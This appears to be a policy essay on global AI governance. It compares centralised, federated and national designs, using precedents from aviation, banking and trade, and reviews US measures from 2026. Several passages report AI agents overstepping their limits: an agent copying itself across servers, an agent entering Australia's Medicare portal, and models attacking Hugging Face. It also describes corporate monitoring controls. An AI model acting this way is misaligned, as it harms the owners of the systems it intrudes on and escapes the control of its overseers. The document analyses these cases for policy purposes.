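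A more serious difficulty is legitimacy. Noema's *The Third Great Decentering* points out that planetary institutions would need a planetary collective identity, which does not yet exist. People put up with losing a national election partly because they regard the winners as fellow citizens. They may be less willing to accept an order from a planetary agency, even if the agency is the right size for the problem.

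### Three AI tasks

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Only the developer and its data centres can guard the weights from day to day. Since a theft could endanger people anywhere, under Blake and Gilman's rule a planetary body would set the minimum level of protection. Companies would choose how to meet it, and states would inspect them.

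The planetary body is less clearly necessary here, because a government that sees its companies' models as strategic assets already wants to keep them from foreign spies. But national policy can change abruptly. According to Chesterman, the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

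A city or region can approve hiring tools, because most of the people a biased tool would harm live near the employer. New York City does something similar through Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which bars employers from using automated tools in employment decisions without a recent independent audit for bias (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Colorado has a state law against discrimination by AI. Local governments may lack the expertise to test software well, and a hundred cities each testing the same tool would waste money. They could share a laboratory, as the police departments Ostrom studied did, and still decide for themselves what to allow.

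Suppose an agent is copying itself between servers in many countries. Its developer or one of its victims will probably notice first, and the companies that run the servers will have to shut it down. But every country needs the warning at once, and no national body has the job of alerting them all. A planetary body could do this with very little power. It would need staff on duty day and night, and permission to pass on a warning without any government's approval. In the Medicare case, such a channel might have avoided the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the briefing of the prime minister's office.

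In all three cases, the rule assigns parts of a task to different levels. The planetary part is small each time, but it is harder to create in some cases than in others. Governments could agree to a warning service without giving up much, whereas a binding security standard would let outsiders judge some of their most closely guarded facilities.

### Whether to centralise

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw on the history of treaties and international organisations. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is much less so. They compare more and less centralised arrangements on six points.

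| Consideration | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One central body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | One central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements make it costly for countries to take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 |
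| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping (choosing the body that suits one's aims) | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO; campaigners left a stalled forum and won a ban on landmines |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

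Some of these examples are stronger than others. The later tariff talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties was not the only reason they took so long. The WTO's influence over environmental treaties does show its power, but it is a poor argument for centralisation. Restrictions on trade with non-members helped to make the Montreal Protocol work, and fear of the WTO discouraged later negotiators from using such restrictions.

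The Montreal Protocol also shows that separate regimes can conflict when they don't coordinate. From 1987 it encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. An amendment resolved this conflict with climate policy nearly thirty years later.

The trade-off between breadth and depth is perhaps the most awkward point for advocates of a world authority. Cihon and colleagues expect a central body either to limit its membership to keep its rules strict, or to weaken its rules so that everyone will join. With several bodies, a major power can accept some agreements and refuse others. That makes it easier to get started, but the power may refuse the agreements that would constrain it most.

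Capture is a danger under both arrangements. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, while many forums favour governments and companies that can afford to send people to all of them.

Cihon and colleagues do not choose a side. They think a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one might prove "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better attempts. They suspect the real obstacle may be geopolitical. The WTO had American backing, and an AI body that lacked the leading powers' support would not gain it by being central. Since they expect fragmentation to persist for the time being, they recommend monitoring whether the bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to.

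### Three premises and their weak points

The general argument for polycentric governance is that different AI tasks need to be handled at different scales, several centres learn faster than one, and failures stay contained when no single institution is in charge of everything.

The three tasks above support the claim about scale, but someone must assign a task to a level before anyone knows how far its errors will spread. Testing an agent inside a company in San Francisco looked like a local matter until the agent got into a server in Australia. Ostrom (2010) raised a similar worry about climate policy, asking whether many separate authorities would lead to inconsistent policies, poor certification, free riding and "leakage", in which an activity moves to where the rules are weaker. Defenders of polycentric governance can answer that a higher level should set minimum standards for any task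 whose errors might spread. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes a lot to advocates of a single body, because the most dangerous AI work would then need the kind of common authority they want.

Ostrom (2009) argues in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that the main advantage of a polycentric approach is experimentation. If five regulators independently try different rules, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Several institutions may also notice problems that a single one would miss. Before Canada's northern cod fishery collapsed, official estimates treated all the cod as one stock and relied on catches far from shore. Inshore fishers, who were catching smaller and smaller fish, doubted the estimates, but the officials who set the quotas ignored them.

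The 67 per cent is useful only if the other regulators can tell which rule worked. For that they need time and comparable data, much of which the companies hold. Farmers can judge a new irrigation rule after a harvest or two, but if evaluating an AI rule takes two years, a rule that worked may suit models that hardly anyone still uses. Learning by comparison is therefore most promising for frequent, measurable harms such as biased hiring. It would help little with a catastrophe that would happen only once, and Stern notes that nobody can study how things turned out on another planet.

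In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) draw on the example of the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. They consider efforts to consolidate AI governance premature, and argue that some duplication is useful because it protects against failure at any one point. They also admit that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add much of its security later.

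Duplication protects people only if the institutions keep doing their jobs. The three independent regulators in the earlier example each missed 10 per cent of fatal flaws, so together they missed only one in a thousand. If each relaxes because it expects the others to catch anything serious, and misses half of the flaws instead, together they miss one in eight, which is worse than one careful regulator working alone. The three do worse than that one regulator whenever each has a miss rate *m* above about 46 per cent, the point at which *m*³ = 0.1. Naming a lead regulator for each task would make it harder to leave the work to others, but would introduce some hierarchy.

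### Who would build it

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance, returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which Chesterman has reviewed. In the book, Maas looks more closely at how a fragmented system changes over time and how its parts might work better together.

Maas studies how AI changes society, so that regulators with limited time can concentrate on the most disruptive changes. He also considers how AI disrupts governance itself, for instance by making old legal definitions obsolete or by helping inspectors monitor treaties, and uses research on regime complexes to examine how overlapping institutions interact. He is sceptical of bans on particular AI techniques, which often have both civilian and military uses, and would rather focus on what systems can do. He sees a role for small groups of like-minded experts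 and states in settling norms early, even if this divides the field further. He offers ways to assess whether a regime is effective, resilient and coherent, but deliberately does not prescribe a design for one.

Chesterman's main complaint is about the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in Maas's book. He argues that Maas explains why "we" need global governance of AI, but not why the states and companies with the power to create it would do so. Blake and Gilman acknowledge the same gap in their own proposal, writing that they see no path to such a radical change but expect that a crisis may make it possible.

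Ostrom's research suggests a partial reply, because the fisheries and canals she studied had no architect either. Her "design principles" were patterns she noticed afterwards, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a less confusing name. The users made the rules themselves because they depended on the resource and had to keep living with one another.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the small group of governments and companies that develop frontier models. They too would suffer in a catastrophe, and they deal with each other repeatedly. But much of the everyday harm from their systems falls on outsiders, who don't help make the rules. If people build institutions only where they expect to benefit, cities will probably regulate hiring tools and states will protect their companies' secrets long before anyone creates a planetary body that could protect outsiders.

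## How federated designs would divide the work

Governments may be more willing to create a planetary body if it requires little of them. Several proposals therefore leave licensing, inspection and punishment to national regulators and make the planetary body responsible for only a few shared rules. A federated design of this kind has to specify who sets the shared rules, who checks compliance, who enforces them, how a country joins, and what happens to countries that stay out. The main proposals differ most on how to treat countries that stay out. Some would restrict trade with them, while others would do nothing, which leaves a reluctant government little reason to join.

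### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) settles all five points. Its certification plan would avoid the veto in the UN Security Council. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would write minimum safety standards with national regulators and companies. It would certify a country only if the country put the standards into its own law and showed that its regulator could enforce them.

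National regulators would issue the licences. A developer would need one for each model that took more than a set amount of computing to train. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP as an example, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Companies that train such models would also need a general licence, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules. Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could lose it by renting computing power to an unlicensed developer.

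Members would use trade to press other countries to join, which a country would do by passing the assessment. They would ban imports of AI from uncertified countries, along with other goods made with it, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues think world trade law allows this, because governments may restrict imports for reasons of safety or security as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily.

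To discourage countries from leaving sanctions to others, a stricter version of the plan would require each country to write the import ban into its own law before getting its certificate. Members would then enforce the rules by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law and put its own certificate at risk. This version would be harder to launch, and it could unravel if a few key markets left and others followed.

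A hypothetical example shows how the organisation could lose its small members. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a small country as much as losing 40 per cent of its foreign sales of AI products. Certification then pays as long as members make up more than 40 per cent of the world market. If every country is a member and the largest market, with 35 per cent, leaves, the remaining members still hold 65 per cent, so small countries do better to stay. If the next largest, with 30 per cent, also leaves, the remaining members hold only 35 per cent, and each small country does better to leave too. The same threshold makes the organisation hard to found, because the largest market could not attract small countries by itself, although the two largest could together.

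Import bans are also harder to apply to software than to ships or timber, because a customs officer cannot see which model wrote the code inside a car. Certified and uncertified planks look alike too, but forestry certifiers solve this by auditing every company that handles the wood. Engineers can mark digital files and record their history, but tracing AI through the economy would be a huge job now that so many programmers use it. The plan also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues start there because private companies build most advanced models and arms control is slow, but this leaves a military laboratory free to do whatever its government allows.

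National inspection would help protect developers' trade secrets, but the IAIO might still need to know something about their methods to write good standards. To keep a limit on training compute up to date, for example, its staff would need to know how efficient the newest algorithms are. A government could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources, but other members would have less reason to accept the standard.

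### What the working precedents can compel

The IAIO's main models are the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Banking supervision offers another precedent, with a weaker penalty.

| Body | What it sets | How it checks | What happens to a country that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Minimum standards for air safety | Audits national regulators and publishes the results | Other countries may restrict its airlines |
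| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Minimum capital for international banks | Members review one another's rules and publish grades | No formal penalty, though other countries may refuse to license its banks |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing | Assessors examine each country's laws and results | A public listing and, in the worst cases, a call for countermeasures |

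None of these bodies can fine a company or overrule a government. ICAO depends on national regulators to act on its standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet them. Mexican airlines kept their existing routes to the United States but could not add any until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although far more people were flying. ICAO explains only part of that decline, since aircraft, radar and weather forecasts also improved greatly.

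The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed in 1988 that a bank should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. A bank with €100 billion of ordinary business loans would need at least €8 billion to absorb losses. The committee's decisions have no legal force until members write them into national law. When its reviewers graded the European Union's version "materially non-compliant" in 2014, the EU suffered no penalty.

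FATF comes closer to forcing countries to comply. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", and banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Many non-member countries also adopt FATF's standards because they see them as in their own interest, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The share of countries complying with the 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. It is much harder to tell whether criminals launder less money as a result.

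Aviation rules work partly because an aircraft has to land somewhere. An AI service can reach customers over the internet, so FATF may be the better guide. Its rules work through banks, which handle most large payments. An AI regime could similarly rely on cloud companies, app stores and payment firms, but none of these can stop people from running a model they already have on their own computers.

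### Designs that rely on goodwill

In a November 2025 World Economic Forum article, *Building trust in AI through a new global governance framework*, Yu proposes a shared core of technical standards for transparency, safety and accountability. Each country would add its own rules for fields such as health, employment and defence. A World Council for Cooperative Intelligence would harmonise and validate standards from existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Willing countries and companies would begin with a "model passport", meant to put transparency into practice. Yu compares the plan to the World Trade Organization, which can authorise a member that wins a dispute to retaliate with tariffs, but he names no enforcer and no consequence for staying out.

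One of his examples suggests that a shared core would solve less than he hopes. He cites early research suggesting that Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT led exposed firms to underperform by around 9 per cent, and he blames inconsistent governance. But Italy's privacy regulator acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies throughout the EU. The inconsistency arose because regulators in other EU countries did not order a ban under the same law.

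Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose a network of hubs with no central council, in which small groups start work that larger ones take up. In 2023, for example, the G7, a club of rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has a wider membership, then developed a way for companies to report on how they follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group that supports it. National AI safety institutes work on testing, while standards bodies turn general principles into technical requirements. Each hub chooses its own members, so a country cannot join the whole network in one step. A country outside all the hubs misses out on the shared work but faces no penalty. The results become binding only where a government puts them into its own law.

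Kerry and colleagues also want safety institutes to practise mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or approvals. Two governments can do this without a world body by agreeing that their rules are roughly equivalent and enforcing them at home. Companies from countries outside the agreement have to repeat the tests in every market. Governments rarely trust foreign laboratories without checks, so Faveri and colleagues look to accreditation networks, whose members check laboratories and certifiers and also check one another. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs such a scheme for electrical equipment, forbids countries to repeat a test, so that none can use extra testing to keep foreign goods out.

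Trust of this kind can take decades to build. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed an agreement meant to cover inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not accept the inspectors of every EU country until July 2019. Faveri and colleagues are more hopeful about AI, with a timetable for governments that begins with common foundations and reaches cross-border integration in the fourth and fifth years. Regulators also have to do more than accept certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on their capacity to cooperate across borders, also counts joint investigations, help with enforcement and rulings on foreign providers. Regulators need these when a product they have all accepted goes wrong.

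*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI systems now hold power alongside people, states and companies. It proposes dividing authority, on the model of American federalism, so that none of the four can dominate. Central bodies could demand documents, audit AI systems and impose sanctions. AI could be barred from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Local communities could veto a system after an assessment of its effects. An AI system's permission to make decisions would expire unless renewed.

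This is mainly a design for liberal democracies, and its global version is only a sketch. Treaties and standards bodies would coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and countries would decide the rest. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not say how a country would join or what would happen to one that refused. Their American model also depends on federal law that overrides state law and a Supreme Court that decides where each applies, and the world has no equivalent of either. The local veto applies only to systems that someone wants to use locally. Australia could not have vetoed the agent that entered its Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running the agent from abroad.

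### One model in forty countries

This example combines certified national regulators with mutual recognition and local overlays. Its division of duties and its timings are illustrative and come from no single proposal. Suppose a company trains a frontier model and releases it in its home country and 39 others, all of which have certified regulators. Three months later, a university laboratory discovers that a series of requests makes the model break into hospital computers.

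| Step | Who decides | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Home regulator, under the shared standard | 30 days |
| Training | Developer, after the data centre confirms the licence | 4 months |
| Safety tests | Home regulator, on the results from an accredited laboratory | 6 weeks |
| Release in the other 39 countries | Each national regulator, which has a short time to object | 10 days |
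| Use in hospitals, schools or courts | National or local regulators | 2 to 12 months |
| Warning about the flaw | Home regulator confirms the report and the common body alerts everyone | 24 hours |
| Suspension | Developer or home regulator everywhere, other regulators on their own territory | Hours |
| Repair and new tests | Home regulator, on the results from an accredited laboratory | 3 to 8 weeks |
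| Change to the shared tests | Common body | 3 months for a temporary rule, 1 to 2 years for a permanent one |

Mutual recognition saves the most time at the release stage. If all forty regulators ran their own six-week tests, they would do 240 weeks of work, largely on the same questions. Even with mutual recognition, each regulator would still need to decide whether a hospital may rely on the model, because health systems and laws differ.

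After the discovery, a regulator should be able to suspend the model on its own territory without asking anyone. Aviation already works like this. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had recently left the airport crashed in the Sinai desert. Trager and colleagues note that other countries may consider such a decision when making their own. ICAO may investigate and suggest improvements, but it does not enforce anything.

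A worldwide suspension should be harder to order than a national one. Suppose each of the forty regulators independently has a 1 per cent chance of raising a serious false alarm in a given year. If any of them could switch the model off everywhere, the chance of at least one needless worldwide shutdown would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent a year. If only the home regulator had that power, the chance would fall to 1 per cent, but this regulator may hesitate to hurt one of its country's most valuable companies. The others could cut off their own users, but they could not protect their hospitals from an attacker using the model in a country that had left it running. A compromise would let any five regulators suspend the model everywhere for a few days. Five independent false alarms in one year would be very rare, but a single mistaken report could mislead several regulators at once if they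 all relied on it.

Suspension works only if the model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. If the developer has published the weights, no regulator can recall the copies. Approval before release is then the last decision that applies worldwide, which is a reason to give foreign regulators more than ten days to object to such a model.

### A careless certifier

Under mutual recognition, a product that one regulator approves by mistake can be sold in every participating market. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing employees, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its approval. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Europe's regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

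The danger grows if developers can choose their certifier. Suppose nine of ten certifiers each miss 5 per cent of dangerous flaws and the other misses half. Together they miss 9.5 per cent if developers spread their models evenly among them, but 50 per cent if every developer goes to the most lenient one.

Trager and colleagues propose two defences against this. The IAIO would judge both a country's laws and its regulator's performance, and it could withdraw the certificate. A leading country could also assess foreign regulators itself, as the United States does through the FAA. Kerry and colleagues rely on duplicate tests to catch errors, but they also support mutual recognition, which reduces duplication because an institute that accepts another's test does not run its own. Repeating a random tenth of the tests would keep most of the savings and might still reveal a laboratory that tests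 poorly.

Yu's council would validate standards, but he does not say who would check the people applying them. A model passport could therefore carry a faulty test result across borders as easily as a sound one. The central auditors and local vetoes in Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' design would help guard against such mistakes within a country, but not against those made by foreign certifiers.

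### Disputes in an emergency

Banking shows what can happen when no regulator is clearly in charge. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International split its operations between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and ran much of its business from London. No supervisor oversaw the whole bank, and its fraud went on for years before regulators in several countries shut it down in July 1991. The next year the Basel Committee said that one home supervisor should oversee each international bank as a whole, and that host countries could restrict banks without such a supervisor.

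An AI company could create the same confusion by basing itself in one country, training its models in another and serving customers in a third. Trager and colleagues give national regulators authority over companies in their jurisdictions and let importing countries control their own markets. That settles most ordinary cases, but the IAIO could not order an emergency shutdown, and the proposal has no rule for deciding between two regulators that both claim authority over the same company.

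The other designs offer less here. In the Brookings network, any hub could warn the others, but none would have a duty to do so or the power to decide for the rest. Yu leaves national security to governments, which would include many emergencies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would temporarily move authority to the centre when fast-growing AI capabilities threaten the whole system, with triggers agreed in advance. Someone would still have to decide whether a trigger had been met, and no world court has general authority to settle the matter if countries disagree. A simple tie-break would let the stricter order stand for a fixed number of days while the regulators argue. A mistaken order would then interrupt service for a few days, which is usually easier to repair than the harm from a dangerous system.

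### Slow amendment

Shared rules can take years to change even when everyone negotiating them is an expert. The Basel Committee finished its post-2008 financial crisis reforms in December 2017 and wanted them in force by January 2022. It later moved the date to 2023, and the EU began applying most of them only in January 2025. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that international standard-setting is usually slow.

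Trager and colleagues would put the details in standards that the IAIO revises regularly, rather than in treaties that every parliament has to ratify. They think a private body, or a partnership between governments and private organisations, could revise the standards faster than an ordinary intergovernmental body. Some governments would object, as they already do to the private non-profit that manages internet domain names, because they want more influence over its decisions.

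Trager and colleagues also hoped in 2023 that governments could agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, in about a month in late 1944. But the Soviet Union stayed away and joined ICAO only in 1970, and a quick agreement on AI might also leave out a major power.

ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, so Yu's council would start from material that was already old relative to the pace of AI development. The Brookings network can move faster. The G7 produced its code of conduct within a year of ChatGPT's release, though agreement was easier because the code was voluntary. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a small central level with real authority and local levels that can act quickly. They warn that large organisations attempting federated AI governance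 risk "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

A federated design depends heavily on what goes into its shared core. General duties, such as reporting dangerous flaws within a day, could stay there unchanged for many years, while a technical body updated the specific tests and compute limits.

### Countries that cannot run tests

Certifying an AI system takes skills that few governments have. Knight observes in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that a small number of frontier companies control much of the talent, computing power and evaluation capacity. Governments then have to rely on information from the companies they are trying to govern, and poorer countries have the fewest alternatives.

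Trager and colleagues have the most practical answer. At a government's request, the IAIO would inspect companies on its territory, and the government would only have to supply the legal penalties. ICAO already gives its members technical help. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a significant safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train local staff, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. An AI inspectorate might find it harder to recruit experts, because it would compete for them with the companies it inspected.

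Mutual recognition lets a poor country use other countries' test results without paying for a laboratory. But the poor country would have little influence over what those countries test, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language the laboratory didn't test. Kerry and colleagues want poorer countries to have a larger role in standards bodies and more money for computing and skills, but they do not say who would certify systems in the meantime. Yu supports inclusion without explaining how to pay for it. The public AI infrastructure that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose could include testing facilities, if the country could afford them.

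Trade penalties make this gap more serious, because a country may fail certification for lack of trained staff rather than for tolerating reckless companies. It could still export goods made with certified foreign AI, but its own AI companies could not sell to members, and the country might be unable to buy the chips it needed to build a better industry.

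## The case for leaving governance to states

Most of the proposed international bodies would depend on national governments for enforcement. MIRI's treaty relies on its members' armies and treasuries, and the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would leave licences and penalties to national regulators. Some people conclude that national governments should keep full responsibility for governing AI, since they would have to do the hardest part anyway.

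### What a state can do alone

A government can tax a data centre, license the company that runs it, send police to search it and put its managers on trial. International organisations can do almost none of this without a government's help. Defenders of national control think it is simpler to use these powers than to wait for a new body to acquire them.

Governments also answer to a public. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, more than 20,000 by early estimates, partly because its risk-scoring software counted foreign nationality against applicants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. This accountability is far from perfect, since the prime minister's party won the most seats again two months later, but voters cannot remove the staff of a UN agency.

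Most of the harm AI does happens where somebody uses it, and courts and regulators already work there. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 under the ordinary law on careless false statements. The tribunal did not need an AI statute, a foreign government's cooperation, or the identity of whoever trained the model. Medical regulators and bank supervisors similarly already know what an unsafe device or an unfair loan looks like, and they can hire people who understand the software.

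### AI sovereignty

The US government holds the most assertive version of this view. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an international summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people.

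Kratsios thinks an obsession with risk gives officials an excuse to centralise power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyrannical control. He also thinks rules aimed at speculative dangers protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He does not want the world to leave AI unused for decades, as he believes it did with nuclear power. At home he prefers to update the existing rules for each sector and use of AI, so that companies can predict future rules.

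Kratsios uses "AI sovereignty" to mean that a country owns and uses the best available technology for its own purposes. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, which he calls unrealistic for any country. A government would buy American components, keep sensitive data within its borders and adapt models to local languages, while its own companies developed alternatives. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the help on offer. The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers, and a new World Bank fund will help pay for adoption.

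This theory of governance is also a sales offer. A country that buys its own data centre gains control over what happens inside it, but no say in how an American developer tests the next model it will want to run there. Washington still uses international arrangements. The National (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American initiative to bring together the countries that are home to the most advanced technology companies and to secure their supply chains. The US standards agency is also organising common standards for AI agents. The administration seems to object mainly to bodies that could bind the United States.

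### Governing AI where people use it

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* reaches a similar conclusion without Kratsios's hostility to global rules. It argues that hope for coherent global governance faded in 2025, as the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries wrote incompatible rules. It recommends paying more attention to the organisations that use AI, such as banks deciding on credit, laboratories developing diagnostics and cities choosing investments, because their choices may determine whether AI spreads useful innovations or discrimination.

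The argument covers the adoption of AI and explicitly excludes chips and data centres, so someone could accept all of it and still want a treaty on training frontier models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think existing institutions may have enough time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in the models, will limit how fast the effects arrive. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), calling such technologies "normal" even when they transform society.

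Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from twelve years to nine. If regulators also find a safe way to halve the trials, it falls to five. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who ignore such bottlenecks, but also people who notice them and don't ask how to remove them. They want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

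They also want society to become more resilient, or better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They do not think aligning highly capable models or keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough, because they expect such models to remain widely available. Much of the work of resilience falls to national and local institutions, which patch software, keep backups and separate sensitive databases, as Australia did with Medicare's patient records.

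This supports national control only indirectly. Kapoor and colleagues do not argue against international bodies, but most of the courts, drug regulators and professional associations that would need reform are national. Their point about bottlenecks also applies best to effects that depend on adoption. It applies less well to cases like the entry of OpenAI's agent into Services Australia's server, which did not require the agency to adopt it.

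Another doubt is that AI might speed up its own development before most organisations outside AI research have changed at all. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun to test it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is wise, since one early failure is little evidence of how models will perform a year later.

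### What Washington did in 2026

The United States is the state most able to act, because most leading developers are headquartered there. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after the White House had invited top AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

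The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. Officials use classified tests to measure a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall below it.

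The order binds federal agencies, but developers take part voluntarily. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or clearance for new models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and has used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Within weeks, though, the administration restricted releases by other means. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. The June order did not prevent this because it left agencies' existing legal powers intact. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House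 Releases Executive Order on AI* that the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had called their analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

These restrictions are the best evidence that a state can keep pace, at least if that means stopping a dangerous step in time. Officials held back some of the world's most capable models within weeks, under powers they already had, and no proposed world body could have matched that. But the restrictions applied to releases. A review before release would not have caught the agent in the Medicare case, which was internal, or one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, which was an unreleased research system.

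The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers training as well as deployment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House now lists SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

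- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they enter other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The board committee could matter most because, under the accord, a team with a warning would also report to directors who do not run the company. OpenAI's executives dismissed warnings that employees gave before the Hugging Face attack, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But directors can ignore warnings too, and the accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks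 said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They promised to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, minimum internal standards will follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. They may therefore hire auditors a month before settling the standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

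| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Who can see it working? |
|---|---|---|
| June order and model reviews | No, only federal agencies | Officials and the developers who take part |
| Summer restrictions on releases | Yes, through export controls and official pressure | Officials and the companies, though customers notice when a model disappears |
| September accord | No | Anyone can read the promises, but the reports go to each company's board |
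| December and January deadlines | No | Outsiders can check announcements, but they have no right to the auditors' findings |

The measure with the most force therefore had some of the least visible rules. Outsiders can read the full accord but cannot enforce it.

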